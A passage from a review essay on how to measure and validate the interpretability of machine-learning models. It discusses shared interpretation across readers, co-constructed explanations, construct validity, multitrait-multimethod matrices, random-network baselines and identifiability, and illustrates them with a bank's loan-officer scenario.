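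4. Calculate the similarity $S$ between the probabilities of each pair of readers.
5. Average the similarities over all pairs of the $N$ readers:

$$\text{shared categorisation} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} S\big(P_i(c \mid s),\, P_j(c \mid s)\big)$$

A common choice for step 4 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the entropy of two readers' averaged probabilities, $M$, with the average of their own entropies. Subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

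$$S = 1 - \big[H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P_j)\big]$$

Suppose two loan officers choose "missed payments" 90 per cent of the time and "fraud" 10 per cent of the time, and two applicants do the reverse. The similarity is 1 between the two officers, 1 between the two applicants, and 0.47 between an officer and an applicant, so the average over all six pairs is 0.65. If all four instead choose each category half the time, the overall share of "fraud" answers is still 50 per cent, but the average similarity is 1.

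Goldberg and Singell call the first kind of stimulus contested and the second ambiguous. The bank needs to know which kind it has, because clearer wording should help with an ambiguous letter, but a contested one may need separate versions for officers and applicants. If each reader answers only once, the bank can't distinguish the two kinds. A letter can also get a high score without being clear. All four readers of the ambiguous letter have the same probabilities, but any two agree about a given letter only half the time. The bank should therefore also report how consistent each reader is.

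The same formula works for associations in principle. The bank could ask readers what they associate with missed payments, for example bad luck, poverty or carelessness. But ten possible associations can form 1,024 sets, far too many to estimate a probability for each. Measuring how much two readers' sets overlap would be more practical.

Relational class analysis, which Goldberg introduced in 2011, infers people's associations from the pattern of their opinions. Suppose three officers rate how convincing they find four reasons for a rejection, from 1 to 5:

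| Officer | Missed payments | High debts | Postcode | Type of phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A and B disagree about every reason, but both separate financial reasons from the rest. C agrees with A about two reasons but doesn't make this distinction. Grouping the officers by opinion would put A with C, whereas relational class analysis puts A with B. The correlations show why if we ignore their sign, since they are −1 for A and B and 0 for A and C. With only four reasons, strong correlations often arise by chance, so a real survey would need more.

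Goldberg and Singell review studies of matters such as music, leadership and politics, not explanations of models. Still, the methods in these studies need only readers, repeated questions and a list of categories, so a bank could use them to measure whether readers understand an explanation in the same way. The bank would need a separate test to find out whether that understanding is correct.

### Explanation as a conversation

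Miller draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who treated explanation as a conversation. After working out what caused an event, the explainer has to present the cause to a particular listener and should leave out whatever that listener already knows. For example, a loan officer already knows that missed payments matter, but she may not know that the model counts a payment as missed when it is one day late.

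Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, argue that adapting an explanation to its listener beforehand isn't enough, because her understanding changes during the conversation and her question may change too. In their view, the two people "co-construct" the explanation. The explainer monitors what the listener has understood and gives her temporary support, called scaffolding. In an experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, pairs who couldn't monitor each other while working on a joint task made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. Rohlfing and colleagues caution that researchers still have to check whether such findings hold for explanations.

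They also describe the process formally. At time $t$, the listener has an understanding $C_t$, which the explainer can't observe. The explainer forms an estimate of it, $M(C_t)$, and compares this with what she wants the listener to understand, $G_t$. The gap that guides her next step is

$$\Delta\big(G_t,\, M(C_t)\big)$$

Rohlfing and colleagues do not specify how to calculate this gap. Even a calculated gap could be zero while the listener is still confused, because it contains only the explainer's estimate of the listener's understanding. For example, an applicant who says "I see" may have understood nothing. Researchers therefore have to check a record of the conversation against a test of what the listener learned.

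*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver et al., 2025), which shares several authors with Rohlfing and colleagues' paper, measured both. The researchers analysed conversations in which 277 people each spent up to 15 minutes learning about a board game, sleep or black holes from the language model Llama 3.1. For some participants, the researchers told the model only to explain the topic. For the others, they also told it to monitor and scaffold. Software then labelled each turn, for example as an explanation or a sign of confusion. The labels go back to a collection of explanation dialogues in Wachsmuth and Alshomary's *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (2022).

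| Measure | Basic instructions | Instructions to monitor and scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Participants' rating of co-construction, from 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Correct answers about the topic | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct answers about applying it | 67.0% | 69.5% |

The extra instructions improved the conversation by the first two measures but did not significantly improve results on either test of understanding. This may be partly because the model scaffolded badly. In the 14 conversations with the extra instructions where a participant signalled confusion, the model's next explanations became simpler for sleep and black holes but 38 per cent more complex for the board game.

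Fichtel and colleagues also noticed that the extra instructions produced more high and more low scores on the first test. They suggest that monitoring and scaffolding helped some participants, and that the average doesn't show this. However, the standard deviation rose only from 15.6 to 16.6 points, and they tested knowledge only after the conversation, so they couldn't tell who had improved. The topics were general knowledge, whereas someone who wants to know why a model rejected her also has to worry about whether the explanation is true of the model.

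### Sensemaking and accounts

The organisational theorist Karl Weick used "sensemaking" to describe how people respond to surprise. They look for a story that fits their beliefs and their sense of who they are, and that is good enough to let them carry on. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar et al., 2022) turns his seven properties of sensemaking into claims about explanations of models. For instance, it claims that people who see several explanations will adopt the one that reflects well on them, and that once they have a plausible explanation, they won't look for a more accurate one. It also claims that people will understand a model less well if they get the explanation before they have had time to reflect on the prediction.

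Kaur and colleagues illustrate these claims with stories about users but don't test them. The apartment experiments offer some support for the claim about timing. When participants estimated each price before seeing the model's estimate, those who saw its weights were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. Most tests of interpretability show the explanation and the prediction together, so their results may not apply to a workplace where people form their own view first. A researcher could test this by randomly varying the order.

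Explanations given at work also have to satisfy colleagues. Sociologists use "account" for what people say or write to make their actions understandable and defensible to others. *Accounts, Accountability and Agency for Safe and Ethical AI* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2020) describes how this works in British breast screening, where two radiologists read each set of X-rays. The first records her decision on a form with a short comment, such as "new", and the second reads the comment and adds his own.

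Procter and colleagues had earlier watched radiologists use a prototype that marked suspicious areas on the X-rays without giving reasons. The radiologists supplied the reasons themselves. One said he had seen such a mark before and attributed it to a type of image flaw that often appears along the edge of the film. Procter and colleagues call this "repairing" the machine's output, and warn that such explanations can be useful but may be unreliable.

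If the researcher had only asked whether the radiologist understood the mark, the answer would have been yes. A more informative test would be to record each reason radiologists give for ignoring a mark, then edit the image and rerun the software. If removing the flaw that a radiologist blamed doesn't remove the mark, the radiologist's explanation was probably wrong.

### Explanations that cite social structure

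In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that some of a model's outputs can't be understood from the model alone. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A for an original and thoughtful exam. The quality of her exam doesn't fully explain the grade, because several students could have written original and thoughtful exams, but only one could have got an A. A good explanation has to mention both the grading rule and that Mary's exam was the best.

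Their main example is an algorithm that US hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's healthcare costs and treated them as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If each additional condition added $1,800 to a patient's yearly costs, a Black patient would have needed one more condition than a white patient to get the same score.

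An explanation of the model alone would probably show that costs were important. If it were detailed enough, a hospital manager could use it to predict every score and so do perfectly in a forward simulation. She still wouldn't know that equal scores meant different levels of illness, or why. Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute the difference to Black patients' worse access to care, which lowered their costs.

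This explanation makes two claims that need different evidence. Researchers can test whether predicting costs causes the bias by training the algorithm to predict illness instead and seeing whether the gap shrinks. No experiment on the algorithm can show why the costs differ, so that claim needs data about access to care. *Theory In, Theory Out* (Radford and Joseph, 2020) similarly argues that researchers choosing what a model should predict need social theory to decide whether a variable captures a social concept, because no technical tool can tell them.

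This explanation helps a hospital decide what to do. If Black patients had lower costs because they needed less care, costs would be a reasonable measure of need. One could object that it is an explanation of American healthcare rather than an interpretation of a model. Obermeyer and colleagues also found the bias without it, by comparing the scores with patients' health. Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that such explanations require expertise that many engineers lack and aren't useful for every model.

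### What a single score can mean

If interpretation depends on the group and the setting, a single interpretability score is an average that depends on who took the test. Suppose an explanation raises loan officers' accuracy at predicting a model from 60 to 80 per cent but lowers applicants' accuracy from 60 to 50 per cent. With equal numbers of both, the average gain is 5 points. If nine out of ten participants are officers, the average gain is 17 points, even though the explanation still makes applicants less accurate.

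However, how much interpretations vary is an empirical question. Goldberg and Singell point out that people sometimes interpret something the same way because its features leave little room for other interpretations, without any cultural influence. If officers and applicants do equally well with an explanation, one score may be enough for both.

The obvious remedy is to report a score for each group. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Guha and colleagues, 2025) did this for a chatbot that explains how a learning system arrived at its description of a category, such as Oscar-winning actors. A language model played six kinds of user, and another model rated the conversations on seven criteria. The chatbot's explanations scored 4.0 out of 5 for depth with a "data skeptic" and 3.0 with a "business strategist". But the strategist's scores varied widely, and no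 people took part. Kalo and colleagues say the simulated users don't necessarily stand in for real ones.

Reporting scores by job also assumes that people with the same job interpret things alike. Goldberg and Singell call choosing groups in advance deductive, and contrast this with an inductive approach that forms groups from similarities in people's answers. A bank could use both approaches, and if it finds that new and experienced officers differ more than officers and applicants do, it should report scores by experience. It would need enough readers to check that the same groups appear in a second sample.

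Another reply is to measure the conversation instead of its result, but Fichtel and colleagues found that people don't necessarily learn more from a conversation that is rated higher. Measuring the conversation is more useful for finding where an explanation went wrong, for example whether the explainer missed a sign of confusion.

Researchers can also report agreement between readers, using a formula like the one for shared categorisation. Agreement matters when people have to coordinate, as the two radiologists do, but colleagues can learn the same mistake from one another. If a whole department believes that the software's marks along the edge of the film are harmless, its members will agree about every one of those marks, including the ones that show a tumour.

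## Checking that a measure captures its concept

Two tests of a concept can agree because both measure something else. For example, if a bank uses two questionnaires to measure how well its loan officers understand a model, officers who want to seem competent may score high on both. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s under the name "construct validity."

### Validity without a right answer

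In the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association decided what psychologists should investigate about a test before publishing it, it distinguished four types of validity. Psychologists assess two of them, predictive and concurrent validity, by comparing the test with a criterion, an independent measure of what they want to know. For a test that selects pilots, the criterion could be how well the candidates later fly. The third, content validity, is how well the test covers its subject. A driving test that included only parking would lack it. The fourth, construct validity, is for concepts that have no accepted criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls it the committee's chief innovation. "Understanding a model" is such a concept, because the bank has no independent record of how well each officer understands the model.

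Cronbach and Meehl's solution was the nomological network, or "lawful network" in Trochim's translation (*The Nomological Network*). The researcher writes down how the concept should relate to other things, then tests whether the scores show those relationships. For example, an officer's understanding of a model should increase with study time and help her explain the model's decisions to a colleague, but it should have little to do with how much she likes her job.

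If the scores don't fit the predictions, either the measure or the theory may be wrong. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model were not the best at catching its mistakes. Perhaps forward simulation is a poor measure of understanding, or perhaps understanding a model doesn't help people catch its mistakes. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) discusses the same problem for tests of language models and recommends suspecting the test first, because machine learning researchers have only begun to validate their tests. This seems sensible for interpretability too.

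### Two concepts and two methods

The nomological network came without a procedure. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied one in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They proposed measuring at least two concepts with at least two methods and correlating all the scores.

Suppose the bank measures its officers' simulation ability (how well they can predict the model) and their trust in the model. One questionnaire has statements such as "I can tell what the model will decide", and the other has statements such as "I trust its decisions". For the behavioural measures, officers predict fifty decisions, and the bank counts how often they follow the model when they had first disagreed with it. All the figures in this table are invented:

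| | Simulation, questionnaire | Simulation, behaviour | Trust, questionnaire | Trust, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Simulation, behaviour | 0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| Trust, questionnaire | 0.70 | 0.15 | (0.88) | |
| Trust, behaviour | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | (0.75) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent a measure's results are, for instance when officers take the same test twice. They are the highest values in the table, as they should be.

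Convergent validity requires two measures of the same concept to agree. Here they correlate at only 0.20 for simulation ability and 0.30 for trust. Discriminant validity requires measures of different concepts to correlate less than measures of the same concept. But the two questionnaires, which measure different concepts, correlate at 0.70. The questionnaire scores therefore reflect the method more than the concept. Officers who tend to tick "agree" on both questionnaires would produce this pattern.

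Noise can't explain the low correlation of 0.20. The usual correction for unreliable measures, which divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises it only to $0.20/\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.80} = 0.24$. Simulation ability and trust probably aren't closely related either, because then the two behavioural measures should also correlate strongly, and their correlation is 0.25.

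"Simulation ability" means predicting the model's decisions, so the behavioural measure is probably the better one, although the table doesn't show this. For trust, the behavioural measure is less clearly better, since an officer may follow the model just to save time.

Computed scores can have the same fault. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) criticises researchers who compute a geometric quantity and rename it as a social concept. A common example is calling low cosine similarity between the embeddings of two texts "novelty". If embeddings had one number for a paper's idea and one for its topic, two papers with opposite ideas about the same topic might have the embeddings (1, 3) and (−1, 3). Their cosine similarity would be (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8, so they would look alike because the topic dominates. The paper recommends listing such nuisance factors beforehand and testing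 the score on texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline on the concept.

### What a claim of validity means

Psychologists disagree about what makes a measure valid. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a measure is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. A thermometer is valid in this sense because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise. Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score.

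Suppose a test of understanding asks a loan officer to predict a model's decisions, and she gets 85 per cent right. On Borsboom's account, the test is valid only if understanding the model is what raises scores, and someone who always answers "approve" might score nearly as high without understanding it. On the inferential account, the bank has to say what it wants to conclude from the score. The score may support the conclusion that the officer could replace the model during a power cut, but not that she would notice its mistakes.

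Freiesleben sees problems with both accounts for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess an ability such as reasoning, rather than to behave as if it did, and research on networks' internal workings has mostly found causes for narrow behaviours such as addition. The inferential account avoids this question, but its critics say it makes validity too broad by including even the ethical consequences of using a test. Freiesleben adds that it offers little help in working out what a concept like reasoning means. He therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network. Borsboom objected that few psychological terms get a clear meaning from their relations to other terms. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks may be too sparse because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas a language model can easily take hundreds.

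Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the causal and inferential accounts as complementary, because the causal account defines validity and the inferential account describes how to establish it. This seems right, though which account is more practical depends on the concept. Borsboom's causal requirement is realistic for representation, because a researcher can change a network's internal state and see whether a score changes with it. For interpretability, it is more practical to ask which conclusions a score supports, because nobody can set an officer's understanding to a chosen value.

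### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the task. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons to show that false positives like these can appear without it. If someone tests 10,000 places and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, about 500 places will pass even if none of them responds to the task.

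*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem in a harder form. It demonstrates the easy form with a BERT model that has random weights. The researchers gave the model 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether patterns in its states correlated with whether a review was positive. Many correlations passed the uncorrected test, but the researchers don't expect them to survive a correction.

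In the harder cases, the effects are too large to be flukes, but random networks have them too. The researchers trained linear probes on a trained network and on 100 randomised versions of it:

| Property | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks |
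| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m, with the trained embeddings kept | The last layers did clearly better than the random ones |

Much of the information about parts of speech is already in BERT's word embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers, so the part-of-speech result doesn't mean that BERT's other layers lack it. Similarly, the embeddings of place names alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while trained layers raised it slightly. The relevant quantity is therefore how much the trained network adds.

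To test this, a researcher scores $B$ randomised networks in the same way as the trained one and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If 4 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p$ is 5/101, or just under 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough for a significant result if none of them matches the trained one, because $p$ is then 1/21, or 0.048.

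Besides comparing against a network with random weights, a researcher can shuffle the labels to see how well a probe does when there is nothing to find, or test a partly trained network to see whether a pattern was already there early in training. She has to choose the comparison that could undermine her claim.

More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, like the result of a clinical trial. Researchers should state which questions about the network the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. They should then report the remaining error and how much the explanation varies with the data, random seed and settings. For a probe, the question might be whether a review is positive, the allowed explanations are linear formulas, and the error is the share of wrong answers.

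The paper argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as limits on a probe's complexity and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its reply to the objection that better methods would solve these problems without new statistics. Its framework doesn't cover exploratory studies, which are meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them, or usability studies, which are about what people understand. It also doesn't cover systems that researchers can't describe as a causal model with a fixed distribution of inputs.

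### Two explanations that fit the same data

Several explanations can still pass a correct test against random networks. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out the alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a tiny network, which could be part of a loan model. The network takes as input whether an applicant has missed payments (1 for yes, 0 for no), copies that value to units A and B, and rejects the applicant if either unit is 1.

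One researcher claims that A alone produces the rejections. She switches B off, and the decisions stay the same. Another claims that B alone does it, switches A off, and also finds no change. Both explanations fit perfectly. Choosing the simplest doesn't help, because they are equally simple. An experiment that sets one unit to 1 for an applicant who hasn't missed a payment can separate them:

| Missed payments | Intervention | Network | "Only A matters" | "Only B matters" | "Either is enough" |
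|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last explanation is right in every row. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, and with unrestricted alignment maps, even swapping internal states can't distinguish them. If several explanations still fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

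Observations can also fit two interpretations equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" is masculine or feminine. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form, and "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron's activity equally well. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is biased, but if it responds to men, the model may just be using the gender given in the sentence. The researcher needs sentences about female doctors and about men with other jobs to tell which is true, because more text like the training data would fit both descriptions.

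Published work has this problem too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a network produced the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both accounts were partly right, but that the papers' methods had made them impossible to compare.

### Naming the causal quantity

Joshi and colleagues also want a claim to specify the interventions that would measure its estimand and the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. A probe measures only association, the first level. Replacing a chatbot's internal state is an intervention, the second level. If the replacement changes how often the chatbot refuses requests, the researcher can conclude that this intervention affects refusals on the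 kinds of prompt she tested, but not that she has found the only refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new tricks.

Claims at the third level are about what would have happened in a single case, for example whether the chatbot would have refused a prompt it answered if its state had been different. Joshi and colleagues consider most such claims unverifiable without carefully controlled data. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with a changed state, whereas a doctor can't restart a patient's treatment from the same point, but the rerun only tests a specific change to the numbers in that state. To test whether the chatbot would have refused "if it hadn't taken the user for a doctor", the researcher first has to know which change to the numbers corresponds to that.

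Even when intervening on a component has a clear effect, that effect doesn't show what the component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts the birds' song, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the two experiments measure different quantities. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting which later states an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

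### Grades for four families of methods

Lee and colleagues want interpretability to meet three scientific standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism again in new runs and on somewhat different inputs. And it should be predictive, by saying in advance how a model will behave in new conditions. They grade four families of methods:

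| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models score expert-chosen concepts, then compute their output from these scores. In a 2020 study of knee X-rays, predictions improved when experts corrected the concept scores, so a wrong claim about a concept would have been easy to expose. But such concepts are hard to transfer to another task. "Attention" refers to pictures of how strongly a transformer draws on each word. Critics say these pictures help people form intuitions but rarely lead to a claim that could be proven false. The low grade for sparse autoencoders fits a 2024 finding that a "refusal" unit from chat data didn't generalise to ordinary web text.

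These grades are judgements about whole families, and individual studies can differ a lot. The claim "this layer has 0.6 bits of linearly usable information about number" is easy to falsify, but "this layer represents number" isn't until someone defines "represents". Both claims may come from the same probe. A reproducible result can also be misleading. The probes on random BERT models would presumably give similar results every time, and the salmon paper warns about findings that any random network reproduces.

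### An order for checking a paper

The questions below begin with those a reader can answer from the paper's text. If the paper fails either of the first two, the later results may be about something other than the intended concept.

1. **What is the claim, and what is it for?** The paper should define the concept and say which people, models and inputs the claim covers.
2. **Does the measured quantity match the claim?** Probe accuracy can't support a claim about use, and ratings can't support a claim about prediction.
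3. **Is the score reliable?** It should be similar with new samples, random seeds or raters, as far as the claim requires.
4. **Does the score beat the right baseline?** This could be a random network, shuffled labels, or an officer who always answers "approve".
5. **Does it agree with a different kind of measure?** That agreement should be stronger than its correlation with other concepts measured in the same way.
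6. **Which other explanation would fit?** The paper should name at least one and report a test in which the two make different predictions.
7. **Does the claim predict anything new?** Researchers should test it on inputs, users or interventions that played no part in finding it.
8. **What is left of the claim?** Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure for validating a test similarly ends by narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

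Suppose a paper claims that BERT's fourth layer represents sentiment, and its only evidence is a probe that clearly beats guessing. The paper fails step 2 if "represents" means that BERT uses the layer's state, but passes if it means only that the state carries information about sentiment. Even then, the salmon experiment suggests that the paper would fail step 4 if the claim is about something BERT learned, because no layer did significantly better than random networks. The evidence would then show only that a linear probe can read sentiment from this layer.

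Few papers will pass every step, and an exploratory one doesn't need to. Lan and colleagues warn that checklists can create a false sense of rigour. A paper can include a random baseline that is irrelevant to its claim, so readers still have to judge whether each test could have exposed the mistake that worries them.

### Where a theory about people fits networks badly

Validity theory makes assumptions about test takers that networks don't always meet, and the simplest example is reliability. A person may answer the same question differently next week, but a network with fixed weights computes the same states for the same input every time. Repeating a probe's test on the same sentences therefore gives almost no evidence of reliability. To assess it, researchers have to vary the sentences, the method or the network's training.

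Correlations across models can also mislead when both scores depend on model size. Psychologists use factor models to infer a few abilities from many test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies such a model to results from a public leaderboard of language models and finds a dominant factor that seems to represent model size. Larger models do better on most tests, and people have no equivalent of a parameter count. If two interpretability scores each correlate at 0.8 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which could be mistaken for convergent validity. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing models of the same size or adjusting for size.

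A language model may also have read the test during training, in which case its score may reflect memorization. The network of predicted relations comes from research on people. A leading theory of human abilities predicts that good reasoning goes with good working memory, but Freiesleben cites studies in which language models reason well but have poor working memory. Either the tests are bad or the human theory doesn't apply to language models. Freiesleben would still start from the human theory, because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense.

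Researchers can also run tests on networks that psychologists can't run on people, such as comparing a network with a hundred randomly rewired copies of it. Psychologists don't always use the tests they do have. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Most of these difficulties disappear when the test takers are loan officers. The bank can use Campbell and Fiske's table unchanged, provided it tests enough officers and doesn't rely on questionnaires alone.
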